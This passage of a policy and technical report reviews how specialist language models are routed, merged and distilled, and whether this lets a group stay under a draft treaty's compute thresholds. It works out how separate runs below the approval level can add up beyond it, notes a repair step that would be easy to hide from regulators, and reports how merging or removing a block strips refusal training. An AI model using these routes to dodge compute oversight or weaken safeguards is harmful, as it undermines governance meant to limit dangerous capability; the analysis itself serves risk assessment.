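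Interference explains much of this gap. According to *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026), no mixing ratio recovers the full skill of both narrowly trained specialists, because each gain in one subject reduces skill in the other. The paper also describes merging a model that gives short, direct answers with one that reasons at length. The merged model could no longer switch between the two styles. Routing avoids this conflict by leaving each specialist's feed-forward weights unchanged.

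This also makes it possible to change one skill at a time. When Morrison and colleagues replaced BAR's code block with a better one and retrained the router, the code score rose by 16.5 points and no other score moved by more than 2. Anyone who has such a model's weights could just as easily remove a block, including the one for safety. The version of BAR without a safety block scored 74.9 on safety tests, compared with 94.0 for the full model, but was within 2 points of it on mathematics, code and tool use.

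Routing still loses some of the specialists' skill. FlexOlmo kept only 77 per cent of its code specialist's score. In BTX, the router almost stopped using the code block unless training penalised uneven use of the blocks. The score on one coding test was 27.4 with the penalty and 19.5 without it. Mixing whole models' predictions can also lose skill. Sukhbaatar and colleagues ran their four models in the style of Branch-Train-Merge, choosing models by how closely the request's wording resembled each model's training data. That system matched the code specialist but kept only 74 per cent of the mathematics specialist's score.

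Joint training's one clear advantage in the table is on code. The BAR specialists scored almost ten points lower than the jointly trained model there, even though the routed model kept almost everything the code specialist had learned. The jointly trained model in Mahdavinia and colleagues' merging experiment also had an advantage in coding.

### Whether compute adds up

If the training compute of separate specialists added up, k specialists trained with compute C each would perform like one model trained with kC. A group could then keep every training run below a compute threshold and still get the performance of a run above it. Four comparisons between combined specialists and a single model hold training compute roughly equal.

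| Comparison | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-Merge, eight specialists (perplexity) | 14.6 | 16.3 |
| BTX, four blocks (average score) | 47.9 | 47.3 |
| FlexOlmo, four blocks (average score) | 47.8 | 46.3 |
| FlexOlmo, three blocks, against OLMo 2 7B (average score) | 52.8 | 49.8 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On these figures, separate training did slightly better every time.

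Two of the comparisons give the specialists an advantage, because the jointly trained model was smaller. In the first row it had 1.3 billion weights, while the eight specialists had 10.4 billion in total. A developer with eight times the compute would normally train a larger model rather than train the same size for eight times as long. OLMo 2 7B was also at a disadvantage, because FlexOlmo used 2.5 times as much computation per token when running. In the second and third rows, the jointly trained model was also a mixture of experts, and it scored at most 1.5 points lower. The FlexOlmo test used only 100 questions per task, so a gap that small could be due to chance.

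The rough equality is not very surprising. If eight specialists each use compute C to train on a different subject, a jointly trained model that uses 8C on the same eight subjects also uses about C on each. The comparison shows that compute adds up across subjects, but not that eight runs on one subject match a single run eight times as long.

Li and colleagues came close to testing that second case. They pooled the text from all eight subjects, split it at random into eight parts, and trained one model on each part with the same total budget. Combining these models gave a perplexity of 18.9, worse than the single model's 16.3. Li and colleagues suspect that models trained on similar mixtures make the same mistakes, so combining them corrects little.

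Another result from the same experiments matters more for compute thresholds. Li and colleagues also trained eight specialists from random weights, with no seed phase, each using an eighth of the budget. The combined system still reached a perplexity of 15.6, better than the single model's 16.3. Averaging the same specialists' weights failed, with perplexities in the thousands. So routing, unlike merging, may not need a common base when each model covers a different subject.

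This may not work for large models. The advantage nearly vanished for specialists with 350 million weights, and they did worse than the single model on kinds of text that none of them had trained on. The largest of these experiments used at most 7,000 hours of graphics-chip time, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP at the chips' top speed. That is less than a three-hundredth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run. Low perplexity on court opinions is also weak evidence that a model can carry out a difficult project.

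BTX, FlexOlmo and BAR can't settle this, because their specialists all inherited a capable base model. In the comparison with OLMo 2 7B, the public model had already trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the additional training covered 150 billion, less than 4 per cent of that number. Combining such specialists adds together only the small amount of training done after they separate.

That amount can still matter under a treaty like MIRI's. By the standard approximation, the mathematics and code specialists in BTX each took about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, the Wikipedia specialist about 2 × 10^21 and the joint stage about 5 × 10^21. Each run is below the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty would require approval, but together they total about 2.4 × 10^22.

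### What each extra specialist adds to a merge

Merged weights follow a different pattern, in which the benefit of another specialist soon becomes small. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Their nine specialists covered five branches of mathematics, three sciences and code. The average loss fitted the formula

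L = F(N) + A(N) / (k + b),

where N is the number of weights in the base model and k is the number of specialists in the merge. F(N) is a floor that the loss approaches as k grows, A(N) sets how far above the floor the loss starts, and b is a small constant. Adding one more specialist to a merge of k lowers the loss by

A(N) / [(k + b)(k + 1 + b)].

If b is zero, adding a second specialist lowers the loss by A/2, a third by A/6 and a sixth by only A/30. In the measurements, five specialists gave about 85 per cent of the improvement from all nine, and six gave 90 per cent. Benchmark scores levelled off sooner, after about three specialists on two Llama models.

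The formula takes this form because an equal-weight merge averages the task vectors of k specialists drawn from a pool. This average differs from the average of the whole pool by a random amount, and the loss from that difference shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The floor is the loss of a model that uses the pool's average task vector. Adding a specialist therefore moves the merge closer to a fixed average rather than adding that specialist's training compute to the others'. Lowering the floor requires a better base model or better specialists. With all nine specialists merged, for example, the loss was 0.739 for the smallest base model and 0.430 for the one with 32 billion weights.

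The early gains are also less impressive than the percentages make them look. With k = 1, the formula describes a specialist chosen at random. When the test covers all nine subjects, that specialist has trained on only one of them, so much of the first improvement comes from covering more subjects. The formula doesn't show that a merged model beats the right specialist in its own field. Wang and colleagues report that merging approaches the performance of joint fine-tuning with negligible computing time, but that can only refer to the merging step, since somebody still has to train the specialists.

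These studies contain no equivalent formula for routed systems, though there are signs that such systems benefit from more specialists. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) describes a follow-up to Branch-Train-Merge in which the best number of specialists rose with the amount of data and compute. Li and colleagues used up to 64 specialists with 350 million weights each. Together these predicted text about as well as a single model with 1.3 billion weights. Training them took 2,565 hours of chip time, compared with 6,144 for the single model, partly because there was no need to keep many chips synchronised.

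### Skills that routing cannot supply

A router can only choose among existing abilities. After Morrison and colleagues added four specialists, BAR scored 28.4 on general knowledge, compared with 28.5 for the model they started from. Its reasoning score rose by one point, and its chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7.

Joint tasks are harder for a router when they need two skills in the same step. With request-level routing, a mathematics problem in Japanese goes to either the Japanese model or the mathematics model. Neither model has both skills, so someone has to split the problem into steps first.

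In systems that mix predictions, as Branch-Train-Merge does, the shares w_j add up to one, so the combined probability of a token can never exceed the highest probability that any specialist gives it. The system can still outperform every specialist over a longer answer. Suppose that an answer has two tokens, that specialist A gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and that specialist B gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each specialist alone produces the whole answer with a probability of 0.09. Mixing them equally raises this to 0.25, and using the better specialist for each token raises it to 0.81.

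A mixture of experts doesn't have this limit. It adds the blocks' outputs inside each layer, and later layers process the sum, so two specialists' blocks can both contribute to a single token in ways neither could alone. It's uncertain whether they do so usefully. In FlexOlmo, each new block trains with the public one, never with another specialist's. The soft prompt experiments described earlier suggest that skills learned separately often fail to combine in one step, although those experiments didn't involve expert blocks.

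None of the four designs has reported results on a task built to require two specialists at once. FlexOlmo beat all of its component models on several broad exams. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in many subjects, it scored 59.9, while the best component scored 57.7. But it could have gained those points by choosing suitable blocks for each question, without combining skills. The closest to a direct test is Pari and colleagues' experiment with mixed activations, in which mixing did worse than training directly on the joint task.

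### Memory and running costs

A routed system, unlike a merged model, grows with each specialist added. FlexOlmo has 37 billion weights with eight blocks per layer, and uses 20 billion per token when four blocks are active. That works out to about 4.25 billion weights for each specialist's blocks and 3 billion for the shared parts. BTX uses 11.1 billion weights per token, compared with 6.7 billion for the model it was built from.

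Developers can reduce computation by activating fewer blocks, but performance falls sharply if too few are active. BAR worked nearly as well with four of its five blocks active as with all five. With three, its mathematics score dropped from 56.2 to 19.5. Li and colleagues could leave out a larger share, since the best 8 of their 64 specialists predicted text almost as well as the full set. Sending each request to a single model takes almost no more computation than running that model alone, though all the others must stay in storage.

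Storing the scenario's five specialists, with 70 billion weights each, would take about 700 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight. A single merged model would take 140. Channel merging, which Zhang and colleagues propose, needs an amount of storage between these two. A channel is a row of weights that produces one output of a layer. For each channel, the method sorts the specialists' changes into a few groups by cosine similarity, merges the changes within each group, and records which group each specialist belongs to. When the router picks a specialist, the software rebuilds an approximate copy of it from the merged groups.

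The method stored four specialists in 53 per cent of the space needed for four separate models. The rebuilt mathematics specialist scored 44.9, compared with 47.3 for the original and 36.7 for a merge of all four by DARE. The rebuilt code specialist scored 44.1, compared with 44.3 for the original and 33.9 for the merge. Using two groups per channel would reduce the storage for the scenario's five specialists to about 280 gigabytes, but each group would have to accommodate more conflicting changes than with four specialists.

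## What developers report about building one model from specialists

AI companies already build some of their largest models by combining specialists. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, twice averaged the weights of six specialists while making one model. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Xiaomi distil several specialists into a single student model. Cohere and Xiaomi report that their combined models kept 98 or 99 per cent of the specialists' scores on average, although Xiaomi's student picked up only a third of one specialist's advantage in web research.

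### Two rounds of merging in Command A

*Command A* (Cohere, 2025) describes an open-weight model with 111 billion weights. Cohere calls it the first large-scale attempt to train several specialists in parallel and merge them. The work after pretraining had six steps:

1. Train the base model to follow instructions.
2. Train six copies of the result, one each for code, mathematics, safety, multilingual work, answering from retrieved documents, and general work with long texts.
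3. Merge the six copies.
4. Train six copies of the merged model by reinforcement learning or on pairs of better and worse answers, again one for each area.
5. Merge those six.
6. Train the final merge as a whole to give answers that people prefer.

Each merge was a weighted average,

θ_merged = w_1θ_1 + w_2θ_2 + … + w_6θ_6,

in which the shares w_1 to w_6 add up to 1. Staff found the shares by trial. They raised the share of a specialist whose subject was doing badly, then tried small variations around the best result so far. Even large changes to the shares moved the scores in a subject by only 2 to 3 per cent, and very few merges failed badly at anything. Cohere also tried task vectors and found no significant benefit. This agrees with the PaLM 2 experiments of Yadav and colleagues, where the choice of method hardly mattered for the largest models.

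Testing the merged models took far more effort than merging them. Averaging six models of this size takes about 10^12 operations, but Cohere tracked 500 performance measures and describes testing as the bottleneck.

Cohere merged specialist models mainly for practical reasons. Six teams could work at the same time, each with its own data and training methods, and the company could rebalance the finished model without retraining it. Cohere said it aimed to keep as much of each specialist's skill as possible, and it did not set out to create skills that none of them had.

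### What the merge lost and how Cohere repaired it

The merged model scored 1.8 per cent below the specialists on average. Most measures stayed within 2.5 per cent of the best specialist, and a few improved. The model lost least on general skills and work with retrieved documents, and most on code. These losses are smaller than those in most academic studies of retention, which used smaller models.

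As with the earlier retention figures, the average doesn't show how much of each specialist's lead over the shared starting model survived. If the starting model scores 70 on a test, a drop of 1.8 per cent from the specialist's score removes 14 per cent of the lead for a specialist that scores 80, but 65 per cent for one that scores 72.

A little further training repaired most of the loss. Cohere ran a small number of fine-tuning steps on the merged model, changing the weights 10 to 20 times more gently than in its main fine-tuning, and many measures reached or passed the specialists' level. Cohere suggests that merging leaves the skills slightly mismatched and that small adjustments correct this. Such a repair would be easy to hide from a regulator who counts compute, because training a model of this size on a billion tokens takes about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the level at which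 MIRI's draft treaty would require approval.

The last step, which Cohere calls polishing, made a larger difference to human judges' ratings. The judges compared Command A, before and after this step, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and ties counted as half a win.

| Type of request | Win rate before polishing | Win rate after polishing |
|---|---|---|
| General | 43.2% | 50.4% |
| Reasoning | 41.4% | 51.4% |
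| Code | 30.0% | 46.8% |

Polishing raised win rates most on code. But people judge style and formatting as well as correctness, and polishing would probably have improved a jointly trained model too. The win rates therefore don't measure how much of the gain came from repairing damage done by the merge.

### Learning from several teachers

Developers used to distill from one teacher model, but they now use several specialist teachers for one student. DeepSeek improved its V3 model's reasoning by distilling from a single R1-series model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) discusses four models that broadly follow the multi-teacher approach: Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2.

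Xiaomi sets out its procedure in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiaomi, 2026). The company first fine-tunes its base model into a general assistant. It then trains specialists in web search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety, mostly by reinforcement learning. The general assistant becomes the student, and training repeats three steps:

1. The student writes its own answer to a prompt.
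2. The teacher for that subject processes the same answer and, for each token, gives the probability that it would have assigned to that token.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

The student's probabilities move towards the teacher's because the training minimises a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At one position in the answer it is

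L = Σ p_S(v) × log[p_S(v) / p_T(v)],

where p_S(v) and p_T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v, and the sum runs over every possible token. L is zero when the two models agree completely.

Xiaomi estimates this sum from the one token the student generated. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the training signal is log(0.1 / 0.6), or about −1.8, and the token becomes less likely. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.8, the signal is about +1.4.

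DeepSeek computes the whole sum, over more than 100,000 possible tokens. In *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) it explains that the one-token estimate varies a lot from sample to sample and often makes training unstable. Its total loss adds up the teachers' losses, each with its own weight:

L_total = w_1L_1 + w_2L_2 + … + w_NL_N.

In both versions, the student writes the answers, so the teachers correct the student's own mistakes. A student that only copied its teachers' finished answers would get little practice recovering from its own errors.

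The choice of reverse KL also affects what the student learns. Suppose two tokens would do equally well and the teacher gives each a probability of 0.5, while the student gives 0.99 to one and 0.01 to the other. The reverse KL divergence is 0.64. The forward version, which swaps the two models in the formula, is 1.61, so it penalises the student much more for neglecting one of the teacher's options. A student trained with reverse KL can settle on one good approach and drop the others. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which trains a model for engineering work from four specialist teachers, uses the forward version. It keeps the teacher's probabilities for the 32 tokens the teacher rates most likely and groups the rest together.

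Xiaomi and the developers of Micius-Flash use only one teacher for each answer, the one for its subject. Like request-level routing, this method has difficulty with tasks that need the skills of two teachers, because only one of them evaluates the answer. The student still has both skills in one set of weights, so it might learn to combine them, especially if it were also rewarded for solving such tasks.

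### Whether the student matched its teachers

Xiaomi published MiMo-V2-Flash's scores before and after distillation, along with the best teacher's score on each test. The table covers the seven tests on which the best teacher was a separate model. Its last column gives the student's gain as a share of the teacher's initial lead.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after | Share of lead gained |
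|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 132% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 119% |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom tasks | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 113% |
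| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |

The student outscored its best teacher on five tests, by at most 1.8 points. AIME has 30 problems, so a lead of 0.2 points on it is less than a tenth of one problem. Average retention over the seven tests is 99 per cent, close to Cohere's figure.

The small leads don't show that the teachers' skills strengthened one another. By default, Xiaomi adds a reward for correct results to the teacher's signal:

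signal = log(p_T / p_S) + α × reward,

where α sets how much the reward counts. The student can therefore learn from a correct answer that its teacher would have thought unlikely. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* makes the same point about a later Xiaomi model, MiMo-V2.5: the added reward means that no single teacher's ability limits the student (*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) also describes a frozen copy of the student that serves as one of the teachers and keeps it from drifting).

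The exception is web research, where the student gained only 2.9 of the 9.2 points by which its teacher led on BrowseComp. This doesn't fit Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in every domain. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find facts that are hard to find online, which takes a long search, so it is arguably the closest of the seven benchmarks to an extended project. The best teacher for this benchmark was also the only one of the seven trained on examples rather than by reinforcement learning, but Xiaomi doesn't establish whether this caused the shortfall.

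On five further tests, no specialist did better than the student, which acted as its own teacher. Its scores still changed, ranging from a gain of 4.1 points on difficult chat prompts to a loss of 3.9 on creative writing. Distillation, like merging, can therefore damage a skill that no specialist covers.

The table probably understates how much the student gained from specialists. Xiaomi's earlier fine-tuning used millions of examples with answers written by its own specialised models, so the "student before" had already learned from some of those models.

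### Opposite changes of method

DeepSeek and Xiaomi have since moved in opposite directions. DeepSeek-V4 keeps most of its predecessor V3.2's post-training, but entirely replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation from more than ten teachers. DeepSeek claims that this largely avoids the performance losses common in weight merging and mixed reinforcement learning. Its benchmark tables don't measure these losses, because they compare the finished models with one another and with other companies' models, but not with the teachers. They do show that a model made this way can be strong. At its release, the larger V4 model had a programming contest rating of 3206, compared with 3168 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, though DeepSeek judged it three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning.

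For *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi, 2026), Xiaomi instead did a short round of fine-tuning and then one large run of reinforcement learning on a mixture of coding, general, visual and cybersecurity tasks. This raised the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, from 58.4 to 72.6, and the smaller model's from 48.7 to 65.7. Xiaomi still uses a form of multi-teacher distillation to broaden the model's abilities, but no longer as the main stage. Both companies produced competitive models, so it seems a developer with enough compute can build one with or without separate specialists.

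### Access and compute

Merging and distillation make different demands on whoever combines the specialists.

| | Merging, as in Command A | Distillation, as in MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Access to specialists | Their weights, with matching architectures | Their probabilities for the student's text |
| Compute for combining | About 10^12 operations per merge, plus testing | A training run, with the teachers running too |
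| Average retention | 98% | 99% over seven tests |
| Lowest retention | Code, among the subject areas | Web research, at 88% |
| Later improvement | Brief fine-tuning, then training on people's preferences | A reward for correct results during distillation |

The distillation method in *Micius-Flash* needs only 32 probabilities per token, which an online service could in principle supply for text a customer sends. But comparing probabilities token by token is straightforward only if both models divide text into the same tokens, as specialists built from the same base model do. When the tokens differ, developers can train on the teacher's written answers instead. Xiaomi, for example, released a 9-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from MiMo-V2.6.

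Neither DeepSeek nor Xiaomi gives a compute figure in its account of the distillation stage, but the amount can be roughly estimated. The standard approximation for training is 6 operations per weight for each token, with 2 for running the model and 4 for working out how to adjust it. In distillation, the student also generates the token and the teacher processes it. Each of these steps adds 2 operations per weight, which brings the total to 10. For the scenario's models, with 70 billion weights, that is about 7 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A group could use about 14 billion tokens, or 1.4 million answers of 10,000 tokens each, before reaching 10^22 FLOP. It is unclear whether that would be enough to combine five specialists.

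Training specialists to these companies' standard could use more compute than combining them. Each step of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning run for MiMo-V2.6 trained on 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. The larger model uses 42 billion weights per token, so one step took roughly 7 to 9 × 10^20 FLOP, not counting the compute for generating and grading the answers. Between 11 and 15 of these steps would reach 10^22 FLOP, MIRI's approval level, so specialists that stay below it would have to use much less reinforcement learning. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on the larger model's run, of which 43.5 per cent went on the training itself, and $0.9 million on the smaller model's.

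Developers can also repeat the cycle of training specialists and combining them. Cohere trained its second set of specialists from the first merged model, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash report proposes turning a distilled student into a new generation of teachers. Skills could build up over several rounds, as with other merging that alternates with training, but each round requires additional compute.

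### Specialists made to fit together

To make its specialists compatible, Cohere started them all from the same instruction-trained model and included a small amount of data from the other subjects in each one's training. It also made merges that left out one specialist at a time, to find any that harmed the others. Small differences in style or formatting between the specialists' training data were enough to cause such harm. The best mathematics specialists sometimes produced worse merges, so Cohere chose candidates by how well they combined with others. Cohere concludes that consistency between specialists matters more than maximizing each one's performance.

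Someone who downloads five finished models from different developers could leave one out and test the rest, but could not change how the developers had trained them. Cohere's loss of 1.8 per cent is therefore closer to a best case than to what this person should expect. The extra preparation that Ramesh and colleagues tested might make up for part of the lack of control over training.

The companies also started from very strong base models. By the standard approximation, pretraining took about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP for MiMo-V2-Flash and 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the larger DeepSeek-V4. Both exceed the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run, so a group under such a treaty would have to start from the weights both companies have published, as in the scenario.

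Much of what the finished models know seems to come from that pretraining. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, the smaller DeepSeek-V4 scored 30.1 as a base model and 34.1 when finished, while the larger one went from 55.2 to 57.9. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the base models saw 25 worked examples first, but the gap between the two sizes barely narrowed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) likewise attributes that model's narrower knowledge of the world to less total training compute. DeepSeek gives mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following as examples of specialist subjects, and none of these aims at factual recall. A specialist trained on a large body of biology texts might add more knowledge than these did.

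## Measurements of hazardous knowledge and behaviour in combined models

No published experiment appears to have combined specialist models that testers had separately judged low-risk and measured whether the result was dangerous. Several studies cover part of the question. In one, merging barely changed the models' scores for hazardous knowledge but greatly lowered their scores on a safety test. In a laboratory trial, people with access to several strong AI models were no more likely to complete a demanding biology project than people who had only the internet.

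### How testers judge a single model

A knowledge test is the easiest check to run. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are a proxy because they leave out the most sensitive facts and test knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them, or is a component of them. Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 25 per cent right.

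Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They draw a weaker conclusion from a high score, because the model may still be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps.

Expert-graded tasks test that ability more directly. Experts set an open-ended problem, such as explaining why an experiment failed, and mark the answer against a list of what a good one should contain. This is slow, so testers can cover only a few subjects. Li and colleagues also object that developers keep such tests private and examine only a few ways to cause harm. A model that does badly on them could still be useful for a kind of attack they don't cover.

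An uplift trial measures what people can do with a model's help. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, give both groups the same task, and compare their success rates.

The developer then compares all these results with a threshold it set in advance, such as giving a novice substantial help towards building a weapon. It may call a model low-risk because the model falls short of the threshold or because safeguards keep users from reaching the dangerous abilities. Some safeguards are built into the weights, for example by training the model to refuse harmful requests, while others are separate programs that screen requests and answers.

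### Which verdicts carry over to a combination

A low knowledge score should carry over if all the parents lack the same knowledge, since merging adds no new data. It may not carry over if they lack different things. Suppose a test has five equal parts, each on a different subject. The base model scores 60 per cent on every part, and each of five specialists has raised its score on one part to 80. Each specialist's total score is then

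(80 + 4 × 60) / 5 = 64.

A developer who investigates only models that score above 70 would not investigate any of the five. A system that sent every question to the right specialist would score 80, and a merged model that kept 90 per cent of the right specialist's score on each part would score 72.

A tester could anticipate this from the parents' results by calculating

expected ceiling = average over the subjects of the best parent's score,

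which is 80 in the example. This is only an estimate, because merges sometimes beat all their parents by a few points. The tester also needs separate scores for each subject and has to know which models someone might combine.

Failure on an expert-graded task is harder to interpret. Two parents can fail the same task because each lacks a different skill, and a combination might have both skills, as in the earlier example of a project with three steps. If all the parents fail at the same step, a combination would probably fail there too. Experts can tell these cases apart if they record where each model went wrong.

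An uplift trial's result applies to the system the volunteers used. Testing each parent model alone doesn't cover someone who has all of them. Jones and colleagues identified this gap in single-model testing. A verdict that depends on screening programs doesn't carry over to the combined model either, because whoever combines the weights can run them without those programs. Refusal training is part of the weights, but merging can weaken it.

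### A model merged with its own base

The most direct measurements of hazardous knowledge in merged models come from Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. They mixed an instruction-tuned model with its base model to try to correct the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes, varying the instruction-tuned model's share, λ, from 0.1 to 0.9. They tested the merged models for safety with WMDP and with ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements for testing how models handle hate speech.

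They did this for Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. The table gives some of their results. A higher WMDP score means more hazardous knowledge, and a higher ToxiGen score means safer behaviour.

| λ | Gemma, WMDP | Gemma, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 56.2 | 43.2 | 60.8 | 60.3 |
| 0.3 | 57.8 | 43.2 | 60.8 | 58.0 |
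| 0.5 | 58.8 | 43.3 | 62.1 | 58.5 |
| 0.7 | 58.5 | 54.6 | 62.5 | 58.3 |
| 0.9 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 58.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned model) | 56.4 | 86.4 | 58.4 | 82.8 |

The WMDP scores changed little after merging. The nine Qwen merges scored between 60.7 and 62.5. Every Gemma merge and six of the Qwen merges scored slightly higher than both parents, but merging probably didn't uncover hidden knowledge of weapons. Most of the Gemma merges also beat both parents on MMLU-Pro, a general exam with no special connection to weapons, so they may just have become a little better at answering multiple-choice questions.

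ToxiGen scores fell sharply when the base model had any share in the merge. When the base model made up 10 per cent of the merge, Gemma lost about two thirds of its ToxiGen improvement from instruction tuning, and Qwen lost all of it. The same Gemma mixture kept 98 per cent of the improvement on difficult mathematics problems and on following precise instructions. A merged model can therefore lose much of the safety its developer added while keeping almost all of the added usefulness.

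ToxiGen scores may overstate the loss. The Gemma base model and the first three merges all scored exactly 43.2, as they would if they gave the same answer to nearly every item. Part of the fall could come from models failing to do the test properly rather than from more hateful output.

In tests by Hu and colleagues, all nine Qwen merges scored below the Qwen base on ToxiGen, by up to 2.5 points, and all nine Gemma merges scored above the Gemma base on WMDP. These differences are small, but both are in the less safe direction, so they don't quite support the paper's conclusion that no merge was less safe than its base model.

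Hu and colleagues also argue that such merges create no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model. That reasoning does not extend to the scenario's five specialists. In each merge they tested, both parents came from the same pretraining run and differed only in general instruction tuning. The two Gemma parents were 0.2 points apart on WMDP and the two Qwen parents 2.4 points apart, so neither parent in a pair had much hazardous knowledge that the other lacked. The specialists would have learned different things in their training beyond the base model, and only merging them would show whether that knowledge accumulates.

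### Safety behaviour when the parents differ

Hammoud and colleagues (2024), in a paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result less safe, according to a summary in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026). This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that merging a broadly misaligned adapter with a harmless one in equal parts removed nearly all of the misalignment.

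Dilution could explain both results. Averaging can weaken a behaviour that only one parent has, whether that is a bad behaviour or a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. The other parent need not have learned anything harmful. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the base models merely lacked the safety training. If all the specialists start from one instruction-tuned model and still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning, averaging should weaken refusal much less.

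Choudhary and colleagues combined two models that had different kinds of safety training. Both came from a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights. One had been trained to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and the other to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model graded requests correctly, refused harmful ones and answered harmless ones.

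| Model | Correct grades | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Merge by plain averaging | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Merge by TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| Merge by DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models kept most of the refusal behaviour but almost none of the ability to grade. A fourth merging method did about as well as plain averaging. All four methods scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, probably because the merged models often refused when they should have given a grade.

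The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not cancel each other overall. The refusal specialist had trained on about 29 times as many examples as the other specialist, and its changes were four to five times as large in every layer. TIES favours large changes, and it kept the refusal specialist's sign in 73.5 per cent of the sign conflicts.

Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusal specialist on as little data as the grading specialist had. Alone, it refused 77.0 per cent of harmful requests. This fell to 69.2 per cent after merging by TIES and to 29.2 per cent after merging by DARE with TIES, about the same as the untrained base model. Grading remained poor with every method, reaching 20.0 per cent at best. Depending on the merging method, the same two parents produced a model that refused most harmful requests or one that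 refused less than a third, so a tester could not have predicted the result from the parents' behaviour alone.

The study covers one pair of specialists built on a very small model, always merged in equal shares. Larger models merged better in the experiments on useful skills, so these losses may be unusually severe. Still, merging nearly eliminated the effect of one kind of safety training, even though the two kinds had complementary aims.

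*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) averages a fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning. This reduces the loss of safety that fine-tuning causes and improves performance on the new task. The arithmetic is similar to that of Hu and colleagues, but it has the opposite effect on safety because the earlier version here has intact safety training.

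*SafeMERGE* (2025) applies the same idea only to selected layers. On a version of Llama 3.1 trained on mathematics, it changed 29 layers of the adapter. The resulting model gave fewer harmful answers than the original instruction-tuned model and solved 78.5 per cent of a set of school word problems, slightly more than before the repair. *AlignMerge* (2025) adds a constraint that keeps the merged model close to a safety specialist. In one of its examples, ordinary merging produces an answer that isn't toxic enough for an automatic filter to catch but still departs from the safety specialist's behaviour.

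All three methods work only if someone chooses to use them. They can help a company that merges its own specialists, but an outsider who wants a dangerous model has no reason to apply them. Song and Zheng also warn that merged models may behave unsafely in ways that none of the original models did, and that nobody can test every possible input.

### From test scores to laboratory work

Even a large rise in a merged model's WMDP score would not show whether anyone could do more harm with it. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks between June and August 2025, the volunteers worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of making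 a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual screening programs. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet-only group.

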